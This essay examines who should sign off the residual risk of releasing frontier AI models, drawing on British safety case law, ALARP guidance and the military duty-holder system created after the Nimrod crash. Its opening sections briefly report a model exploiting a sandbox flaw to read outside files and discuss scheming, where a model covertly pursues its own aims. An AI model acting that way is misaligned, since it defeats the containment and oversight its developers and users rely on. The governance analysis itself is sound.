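# Who should be allowed to sign off the residual risk of deploying frontier AI

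## What it means to sign off a residual risk

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, can still do serious harm after their developers have tested them and added safeguards. Engineers call the remaining risk the residual risk. Before a model is deployed, someone with authority has to decide that it may be deployed despite that risk. When this decision is recorded, it is called a sign-off, or risk acceptance. Nuclear operators, air forces and space agencies have long had rules about who may make such decisions, while the companies that build frontier models mostly write their own.

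One such decision came in September 2026, when Anthropic released a new version of its language model Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two forms of the model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. During external testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low rather than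 very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

No result on that list settles whether to release the model. Someone had to weigh the results and decide, and Anthropic released it. The two forms also show that residual risk depends on the particular release. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but their safeguards and users differ, so their residual risks differ too. Two months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were the reason it could offer the successor to everyone.

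### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from industrial safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, and its guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. HSE's example is a worker's chance of dying in an accident at work in Great Britain, which is less than one in 100,000 per year. In the Anthropic release, the model's knowledge of weapon-making is a hazard, and the risk is the chance that somebody uses that knowledge to hurt people, together with how many they would hurt.

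Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) stress in *Acceptable Misalignment* that residual risk is the potential for harm that remains once precautions are in place, not the damage that remains after something has gone wrong. They give the example of a playground builder who lays soft ground, leaves no sharp edges and puts up warnings for parents, though children will still fall. A council officer who knows this and signs the form to open the playground has accepted the residual risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give an AI example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and a developer might accept the remaining risk. That figure gives the likelihood of scheming but not the harm it could do, and risk in HSE's sense includes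 both.

The duty holder is the person or organisation that the law, or some other rule, requires to control a risk. For the wet staircase, that is the employer. The duty holder and the signatory can be different, although Feakins and colleagues treat them as one when they write that the "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. Where the duty holder is a company, as it often is under British safety law, an individual has to sign on its behalf.

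British law generally requires a duty holder to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not to remove it altogether. The duty holder must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, which is obviously disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which obviously is not. Most real decisions lie somewhere between, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them. Its inspectors usually compare a duty holder's precautions with established good practice, which may not exist for a new technology. HSE also warns its staff that some risk remains, and accidents will sometimes happen, even when a duty holder has done everything the law requires.

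HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands, and tolerate it when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further where possible. Road traffic, for example, was killing over 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time, and people kept driving while the state used road design and legislation to reduce the deaths. A tolerable risk in this sense must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The phrase "risk acceptance" is therefore a little misleading, because much of what managers and officials sign off is tolerable at best, and signing it off ought to carry a duty to keep looking for improvements.

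A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model whose top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. That claim rests on claims about particular dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. These rest in turn on the controls that the developer applies before, during and after release, and on the data that support each control. They also criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far because these rely mostly on tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that testing is only one step among many. A signatory who first sees the safety case at release can do little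 about the earlier steps except refuse to sign.

### Four roles in one decision

Writing a safety case is a different job from accepting the risk it describes. A sign-off involves at least four jobs: producing the evidence, challenging it, deciding, and answering for the outcome. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. Someone would later add what happened.

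For Fable 5.1, most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own testers and some from outsiders such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Challenging a release takes more than supplying test results, because a challenger has to look at the whole case and say what is wrong with it while the decision can still change. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the release going ahead, and that the record should show whether the decision-maker accepted the objection, overrode it or ignored it.

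*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's safety framework, under which certain executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. They receive the capability assessments along with a recommendation that makes the case for deployment, including the claim that the model's benefits outweigh "any residual risk". Unless someone else is assigned to argue against deployment, the officers must challenge that case as well as decide on it.

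The people who approve a release may also not be the ones who answer for its outcome. A chief executive may resign over a release that a deputy approved, and a committee may approve one that nobody ever has to account for. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the obligation to explain a decision, from accountability, which exists only where the explanation can lead to a correction, a reform or a sanction. They write that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Their proposal is untested, and they say that the theories they draw on do not establish that it will work.

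### Whose risk it is

The meaning of a signature depends on who would suffer the harm. By HSE's figures, someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend has about a one in 100 chance of dying from it in a year. The climber takes the risk and gets the enjoyment, so nobody else needs to sign. A company that puts its savings into a product that may not sell accepts a risk to the organisation. Its owners may lose money, but they chose to invest, and the company has rules about how much each manager may risk.

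HSE notes that the people who live near a dam carry the danger while people further away share the benefit. The neighbours are third parties, who neither run the dam nor agreed to take part in it. HSE observed that people demand far lower levels of risk from activities that others impose on them than from those they choose. It also held that the people who have to bear a risk, and not experts alone, should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable. Van Lier and colleagues argue similarly that whether the residual risk of an autonomous robot is justified depends partly on who bears it and who has the power to accept it. Acceptance of a technology by a market or a majority does not settle the question, because the people affected may lack information or realistic alternatives.

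A single AI release can combine these kinds of risk. The developer risks its own money and reputation, and may also endanger people who have never used the product. An executive has authority over the company's money, but authority over those people's safety has to come from somewhere else. Even so, a single signature may cover both risks.

### Why rules name a person

Many organisations have left such decisions to no one in particular. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for it.

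In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson rejects the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true, but if it excuses one employee it excuses the next, and so on until nobody is responsible. He is equally critical of executives who plead ignorance. He holds them responsible even for a particular mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

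AI releases fit this pattern closely. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Each may look reasonable to the person who makes it without looking like a decision to accept a risk of serious harm.

Banking has already faced this problem. In Britain, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found that top bankers had dodged accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes a similar problem more generally: many supervisors viewed boards and senior management as collective bodies, which meant individual executives could avoid accountability. The Commission's remedy, which the Bank of England (2013) welcomed, was to assign key responsibilities to specific individuals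 who know about them and have formally accepted them. Someone who has accepted a responsibility in advance cannot easily claim later that they were unaware of it or that it belonged to everyone. The Bank of England still expected the board as a whole to make some decisions.

Thompson's remedy is similar to this one. He would name overseers in advance to watch for faults in the organisation's structure and get them corrected. They need both independence and knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict, because the most useful knowledge comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who work there. Any choice of signatory for an AI release involves the same conflict, since the people who understand the model best usually work for the company that wants to release it.

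Naming a signatory also risks creating a scapegoat. The organisation disciplines or dismisses that person but leaves the faults that caused the harm in place. Thompson points out that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis is more than one individual could reasonably answer for, and that blaming people who could not have prevented it is unfair to them and weakens everyone else's incentives. In other cases, a leader publicly "takes responsibility" but suffers no consequences.

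Naming no one also has drawbacks. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that if the report had included a single paragraph criticising Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time of the attacks, newspapers would have written about nothing else. Thompson calls this reasoning understandable, but thinks an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for later decision-makers.

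One way to limit the danger is to avoid strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Under the British banking plan of 2013, a senior banker would face discipline for a breach in their area only if they had not taken reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to preserve the whole chain of evidence and challenge around the named person, who should be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful. They also want any later review to judge the decision on what was known when the signatory made it. A review based only on results would reward people for avoiding risk, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. These safeguards work only if a reviewer can tell a reasonable decision from a careless one.

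### Two difficulties with frontier AI

That assumption is weaker for frontier AI, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. Feakins and colleagues write that large language models present risks "of uncertain quantity or harm". Developers tend to describe the risk in words. An earlier Anthropic risk report, for example, gave its overall assessment as "Very low, but higher than for previous models", which compares models without putting a figure on the risk of any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how developers could apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Those outsiders would also bear much of the harm, and when they read "low" in one developer's report, they cannot be sure that a rival developer would have used the same word for the same risk.

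## When British courts let a known risk remain: Edwards, Marshall and Baker

Since at least the 1930s, British judges have decided whether employers could lawfully leave a known danger in place. Usually someone has been injured, and the court asks whether the employer could reasonably have done more to prevent it. A person signing off a risk has to answer a similar question in advance. Much of the law comes from two cases about rock falls in mines and one about noise in knitting factories. These cases also indicate how a court would treat a form on which a manager had accepted the risk.

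### The mine owner's burden

The words "reasonably practicable" come from safety statutes. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to fence dangerous machinery and to secure the roof and sides of every underground passage that miners travelled. An owner who breached these duties was liable unless he could prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. In *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), an engineer had taken the guard off a machine to repair and test it, and another worker accidentally put his hand in the moving parts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the employer. Lord Atkin reasoned that the danger lasted only a few minutes, and that the time, trouble and expense of any other protection would have been out of proportion to it.

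The Court of Appeal built a general test on this reasoning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along a travelling road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it, in this case a fossilised tree. Miners knew about glassy slants and had seen some in the same road, but no inspection would have found this one.

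The Board argued that since nothing marked out the dangerous places, it would have had to support every road in every mine, which was an impossible burden. Lawyers on the other side replied that cost was never an excuse. All three Court of Appeal judges accepted that a precaution could cost too much, but held that the Board had not proved that this one did.

Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the precaution would require. The owner may omit the precaution only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The owner must do this weighing before the accident, and so based on what it knew or should have known by then.

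The owner bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is missing. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case note from a legal advice organisation, explains that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that the Board might have argued that it had taken over the country's coal mines less than a year before the accident and could not have repaired everything at once. A plan that gave some areas priority could have shown the court why this road had to wait, but the Board brought no such evidence.

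The judges disagreed about what the owner should weigh. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, while Lord Justice Asquith was willing to consider all the roads in the Board's mines, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would give way. An AI developer could similarly weigh a safeguard against the risk of one release or of every release it expects to make. Spending a year building a safeguard may seem excessive for one release but reasonable for ten.

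### A flaw that nobody could detect

Five years later, a mine owner won a similar case in the House of Lords. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), the law reporters' entry on an earlier stage of the case, describes how marl, a soft rock, fell from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a workman. Slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall, was the cause. According to ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), on the final appeal, the mine had a system of tapping the roof but did not prop it. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof and therefore should have done so.

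The UK Supreme Court summarised the main speeches in *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), the later case about noise. Lord Reid began from the position that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. He gave four reasons why propping every roof was unreasonable: the danger was very rare, the trouble and expense would have been considerable though not prohibitive, props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have given the miners a false sense of security.

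Only the second of these reasons concerns cost. The others can fit into Asquith's weighing of risk against sacrifice if we count only the risk that the props would really have removed and subtract any carelessness they encouraged. But Lord Keith knew of no general rule or test that could safely measure the duty, and was not prepared to accept that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle the matter by itself.

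The duty covered slickenside even though the owner had no way to detect it. Lord Tucker, who had also sat in *Edwards*, said that a "secure" roof need not withstand an earthquake or an atom bomb, but must be secure against all the known geological hazards of mining. Slickenside was a known hazard, so the owner still had to justify doing without props, and it succeeded for the reasons Lord Reid listed.

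Frontier models have hazards like this. Developers know that a model may covertly pursue its own aims, but a test that finds no sign of this does not prove that the model is free of it. On Lord Tucker's reasoning, a developer could not answer a claim merely by saying that it had tested the model, the equivalent of tapping the roof, and found nothing. It would also have to explain why it had left out precautions that, like props, work whether or not anyone detects the flaw, such as limits on what the model can do without human approval.

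The comparison favours the developer less than it first appears to. The Lords could treat a fall from slickenside as very rare, presumably because people had seen few of them in a long history of mining. Frontier models have no such history and could do much more harm than one rock fall, so a developer would find it hard to use Lord Reid's first reason. His last reason, the false sense of security, may even count against a developer that relies on a partial safeguard and lets its staff treat the problem as solved.

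### When an official body has called the risk acceptable

The employers in *Baker*, unlike either mine owner, could argue that they had kept to a limit published by a government department. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. The trial judge found that the noise had caused her slight hearing loss and contributed slightly to her tinnitus, and valued the injury at £5,000. The Department of Employment's 1972 code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels. Sound energy doubles with every three decibels, so the limit allowed about three times as much energy as she received. The code warned that keeping to the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's hearing is much easier to damage than others'.

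The Factories Act 1961 required every workplace to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Mrs Baker lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost again in the Supreme Court by three votes to two. Lady Justice Smith, who gave the main judgment in the Court of Appeal, held that a workplace which deafens someone is unsafe for that person, whatever people believed at the time. The employer then has to remove the risk unless the cost and difficulty substantially outweigh it. She saw no reason why it should matter that an official body had called the risk acceptable.

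The majority in the UK Supreme Court thought it mattered a great deal. Lord Mance wrote that "there is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety", and that a court must judge a workplace by the knowledge and standards of its time. Otherwise, he argued, employers would have to investigate risks that no responsible firm then thought needed action. Lord Dyson added that if the size of a risk is relevant, an official statement that the risk is acceptable must be relevant too, because it is good evidence that the risk is very small. Factory inspectors and HSE had themselves worked to the 90-decibel limit.

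Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr pointed out that the code had told employers that some of their workers could lose hearing at noise levels below the limit, without estimating how many or how badly. From 1976, a British Standard allowed employers to work out the proportion. The trial judge had also found that ear protection was never so costly or difficult that a reasonable employer could refuse to offer it, and nobody challenged this finding. If the court had simply weighed the risk against the price of ear protectors, as Asquith described, the employers would probably have lost.

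Lord Kerr particularly criticised a noise consultant who had given evidence for the employers. The consultant accepted that his advice had addressed how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. In Lord Kerr's view, an employer should not escape liability because it asked its expert the wrong question. Lord Clarke observed that the science had hardly changed since 1970. Industry and regulators had instead changed their opinion about how much risk they could disregard.

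The majority's approach protects employers from hindsight, and a signatory who has to decide before all the facts are known needs some such protection. The approach also meant that a minority of workers continued to lose their hearing for years although a cheap precaution was available.

Courts would not give a developer's own safety framework the same deference. Lord Dyson said that following an official code is often, but not always, a defence to a negligence claim. The defence may fail if interested parties have lobbied to lower the standard, if workers, employers and legislators have all become resigned to the danger, or if the code has fallen behind the science. He thought employers could rely on the 1972 code because an expert committee had prepared it carefully. A company that writes its own standard is an interested party, and in AI a standard can fall behind the science within months.

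Common practice among competitors is weaker still. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1952), a window cleaner fell from a sill when a loose sash closed on his fingers. His employer said it had only followed the trade's normal practice. Lord Reid said the danger was so obvious that the employer should have guarded against it even if the rest of the trade did not.

### Firms that knew more than the others

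The 90-decibel limit protected some employers in *Baker* for longer than others. Pretty Polly, a hosiery maker, and Meridian, part of the textile group Courtaulds, understood by the beginning of 1983 that noise between 85 and 90 decibels could damage some workers' hearing. The trial judge allowed them two years to act. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, they were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, while the average employer was not liable before 1990. The court treated Mrs Baker's employer as average, so she received nothing.

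Much of the evidence against the two firms came from their own files. In December 1982, a department at Pretty Polly wrote in a memorandum that working at 90 decibels meant accepting a certain risk of hearing damage. A table in the memorandum gave the risk after 40 years as zero at 80 decibels, 10% at 85 and 21% at 90. A manager circulated much the same table in 1985 and wrote that even at 85 decibels "we are accepting a certain risk of damage for our employees". At Courtaulds, the legal department and the medical officer recommended hearing protectors for everyone working in noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The group meanwhile opposed a proposed European limit of 85 on economic grounds, without arguing that such noise was harmless.

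Pretty Polly's papers came close to a written risk acceptance, because in them the company identified the danger, estimated it and stated that it was running the risk. They did not help the company in court, where the judge used them to establish what it had known and when.

The majority disagreed about whether this result was fair. Lord Mance thought that the two firms had merely taken a stricter view than others of which precautions were desirable, without learning anything new, and that failing to act on that view was not negligent. Lord Dyson held that a firm could not go on relying on the official limit once it had concluded that the limit was no longer good enough. His view fits the test that the courts had used since *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), in which the judge said that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

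Lord Mance's objection still has some force, because such a rule can reward a firm for not looking. Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, carried out no noise surveys, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. The court gave the company the later date. The *Stokes* test limits the problem, since it covers what an employer ought to know as well as what it knows, and requires the employer to keep reasonably up to date. In *Baker*, though, the majority did not think an ordinary firm ought to have consulted the 1976 standard.

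Frontier AI developers would struggle to present themselves as average employers, because they know more about their models than any regulator does, and some publish what they find. When Anthropic published its findings about weapons, it also created a record of what it knew. A rival that ran fewer tests would have less on record. Unless a court were willing to say that the rival should have run more tests, the more careful company would face the higher standard. Requiring every developer to run the same core tests would remove most of the legal advantage of testing less.

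### Whether the disproportion must be gross

*Baker* also cast doubt on "gross disproportion", the best-known part of Lord Justice Asquith's test. Lady Justice Smith had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could leave out a precaution. In paragraph 84, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires the employer to show only that it did everything reasonably practicable. If he is right, "gross" is unjustified too, since it is a stronger word and is not in the statute either.

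The remark probably does not bind later courts. Lord Mance himself said that he did not need to consider whether ear protectors were reasonably practicable, because he had already decided that the workplace was safe by the standards of its time. Lord Dyson also said that the question did not arise, and he adopted Lord Mance's paragraphs 82 and 83 without mentioning paragraph 84. Lord Saville agreed with both of them briefly, without addressing the point. Lord Kerr, with Lord Clarke's agreement, held that the employer must show a gross disproportion, so two judges clearly supported this stricter test and one clearly rejected it.

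HSE's guidance still uses the word "grossly", so an employer who relied on Lord Mance's remark would be at odds with the regulator. The difference matters most in close cases. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer twice what the reduction in risk is worth, and that both could be measured. The developer could leave it out under a simple comparison, but would probably have to adopt it under the stricter test, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. The stricter test also leaves a margin for error, which a developer that cannot measure the risk well is likely to need.

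### People outside the firm

The injured people in these three cases were all workers. Parliament extended the duty to outsiders in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees, and section 3 requires them to run their business so that other people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. Both duties are limited to what is reasonably practicable. Because section 3 refers to exposure to risk, an employer can breach it before anyone is harmed.

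The House of Lords considered both sections in *R v Chargot* (2008). Lord Hope explained that they prescribe a result and leave the means to the employer. An employer that does not achieve the result is in breach unless it can show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board failed to discharge this same burden. Lord Hope also said that the Act covers only material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, and does not aim to eliminate all risk.

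Section 3 therefore gives outsiders the same standard of protection as employees, even though HSE has observed that people are less willing to run risks that others impose on them. A court could still take that reluctance into account when it decides what is reasonable.

Lord Reid proposed a stricter rule for risks to strangers in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A cricket ball had flown over the fence of a ground and hit a woman standing in the road outside her house. A few balls had gone over the fence before, but in 38 years none had injured anyone, and the House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so small. Lord Reid added that if the risk had been substantial, the difficulty of preventing it would have been irrelevant. In his view, a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk to passers-by should not play there at all. None of the other judges endorsed this, and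 the courts later moved towards weighing risk against cost in negligence cases generally.

His rule would suit some of the dangers of frontier AI better than Asquith's balancing test. Under his rule, no commercial benefit can justify an activity if its risk to outsiders is more than very small. A signatory would still have to estimate the risk, but would not have to weigh it against what would be lost by delay. However, many ordinary activities would break the rule. Driving creates a substantial total risk to other people, and nobody suggests banning it.

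None of these cases involved software, and it is an open question whether section 3 covers the public release of an AI model. The company would have to be subject to British law, and a prosecutor would have to show that the way the company ran its business exposed people to the risk, even where a user caused the harm.

### What a signature is worth

The statutes in these cases impose a duty on employers, limited only by what is reasonably practicable, and give them no power to accept a risk. The court decides for itself whether the employer met that standard, so a manager's signature cannot settle the matter. It can show that someone did the weighing before the accident, which the Coal Board's officials had not done, and it can preserve the facts that person relied on. All five judges in *Baker* agreed that a court should judge reasonable practicability by what the employer knew or should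 have known at the time, so a good record made then helps an employer who acted sensibly. It helps the other side just as much if it shows that the employer knew of a cheap precaution and did not take it.

An employer cannot delegate the duty either. Lord Mance described the duty under the Factories Act as non-delegable. The employer may use its own staff or independent contractors to do the work, but it remains responsible for whether they take every reasonably practicable measure. A developer under a similar duty could hire outside evaluators and use their report as evidence, but it would still be responsible for what they missed. The developer would also keep the duty if it named an executive to sign. Some laws make directors personally liable as well, but the company remains liable.

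In these cases, the only acceptance of risk that protected employers was the 1972 code. A government department issued it for the whole of industry, on the recommendation of an advisory committee that represented both employers and workers, so the employers who relied on it had not set the limit themselves. A developer that signs off its own model under its own framework has no comparable authority to rely on, and would have to persuade the court that it could not reasonably have done more.

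## The Nimrod crash and the military officers who accept risk to life

In British military aviation, named officers have the authority to accept risks to life and answer personally for those decisions. The system was created after a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in 2006. A Ministry of Defence team and its independent adviser had both signed off the aircraft's safety case without reading it properly.

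### How the safety case missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated its loss, described what happened in a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two warnings, one of them for fire. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

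Haddon-Cave thought the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. But BAE Systems, successor to the companies that built and modified the Nimrod, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The danger built up in stages. The manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Regulations of 2002 then required a safety case for every military aircraft, and preparing the Nimrod's was the best chance to notice the combined effect of the three changes. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team in charge of the Nimrod fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent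 adviser.

Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the reprinted summary of his 2009 review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had neither closed nor classified Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer and gave the impression that the job was complete. The MOD team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ later signed it off too, without reading any of them.

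The MOD team then dealt with the hazards that were still open and classed H73 as "Tolerable". So someone formally accepted the fatal risk, based on an assessment that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic. The arrangement assigned one organisation to produce the evidence, another to challenge it and a third to decide, but all three failed. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

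People who might have spotted problems had no part in writing the Nimrod's safety case. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base had helped to write it, and that very few knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for what could go wrong instead of setting out to show that the aircraft was safe.

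### Who was responsible

Haddon-Cave found an organisation so complicated that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what, with a great many committees and working parties on safety. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his Nimrod Review, traces much of this to a defence review in 1998. The MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for its aircraft. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a layer of two-star officers (air vice-marshals or major-generals) from the chain through which it delegated authority over airworthiness.

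The head of the Nimrod team, Group Captain George Baber, had worked directly below that layer. He told the review that he felt "abandoned" when it was removed. His job combined running the fleet with delivering the savings, and others described it as "awesome". A former senior officer said that ambitious officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

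The review criticised ten individuals as well as the organisation: three at BAE Systems, three in the MOD team, two at QinetiQ and two successive heads of military logistics. Haddon-Cave wrote that the pressures on Baber partly explained his failures but did not excuse them. Dennis Thompson took a similar position on public officials, arguing that an account of a failure should cover both the structure and the people in it. Including the heads of logistics also made it harder to treat Baber as a scapegoat for cuts that his superiors had ordered.

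### Whether to keep flying

The inquest into the deaths raised the question of whether to continue an activity when a further precaution is known but not yet in place, which any signatory may face. Baber told the coroner that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known in 2004 what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the online discussion *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the MOD had made certain repairs, and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected both conclusions. He thought the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and that the ministry's problems lay in its structure, culture and procedures rather than in indifference.

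Both sides had some basis for their position. If repairs to a whole fleet take a year, an operator that has started them and restricted its flying in the meantime can argue that it is doing all that is reasonably practicable. On the day the review appeared, the Ministry of Defence said it had stopped refuelling the Nimrod in mid-air, which removed the most likely source of the fuel. But grounding the fleet is also a precaution, and it takes effect immediately. Under the *Edwards* test, an operator that keeps flying has to show that the missions it would lose by grounding the fleet grossly outweigh the risk to the crews.

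*Journey to ALARP*, later guidance from the MOD's equipment and support organisation (DE&S), sets out an order of decisions for such cases. Officials first decide whether the risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with the aircraft flying normally. If it fails either test, they decide whether restrictions on the aircraft's use would make it meet both. They may approve flying now while setting a date for further work. If no restriction is enough, the activity stops, unless stopping would be a greater danger to safety or national security.

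### The duty holders

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons that the government would create a military aviation authority, as the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. This regulator now writes the rules on who may accept risk to life. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, most recently revised in November 2024, sets three levels of duty holder:

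- The senior duty holder is the head of the Royal Navy, the Army or the RAF, who holds the role by virtue of the post.
- The operating duty holder is a two-star officer with a flying background, who owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in their area.
- The delivery duty holder is normally the commander of an air station.

The head of each service appoints the duty holders at the other two levels by name. Each candidate must have experience supervising flying, and the regulator must endorse the appointment based on the evidence. The officer takes a course before starting and formally accepts the responsibilities, much as senior British bankers were to do under the 2013 plan. A new duty holder must also review every existing risk to life in their area and be personally content with each one, so they cannot rely on their predecessor's acceptance.

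Duty holders must stop routine flying if they find a risk that they cannot show to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They report through their own line to the Defence Secretary, and the ordinary chain of command may not direct or try to influence them on air safety. This separation is limited, because duty holders are also commanders, and their next promotion presumably still depends on officers who want the aircraft to fly.

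### One risk at each level

How senior an officer must be to accept a risk depends on the size of the risk. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* grades each risk by its worst credible outcome and how often that outcome is likely to occur. A risk is "catastrophic" if it could kill three or more of the people engaged in the activity, or one member of the public. It is "critical" if it could kill one or two of those engaged. The two lower categories cover injuries.

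| Likelihood | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Occasional (once or more a year) | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Remote (once or more in 10 years) | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable (unlikely in 10 years) | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Delivery duty holders own low risks, operating duty holders own medium and high ones, and senior duty holders own very high ones. These grades come from the 2025 issue of the rule. The regulator replaced that issue in June 2026, but the Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2026) describes the revision as a minor change in terminology.

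In a worked example from the DE&S guidance, an accident that could kill two people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the equipment has 20 years of service left. If the two people are the crew of a small aircraft, the severity is critical but the likelihood is improbable, so the risk is graded low and the station commander owns it.

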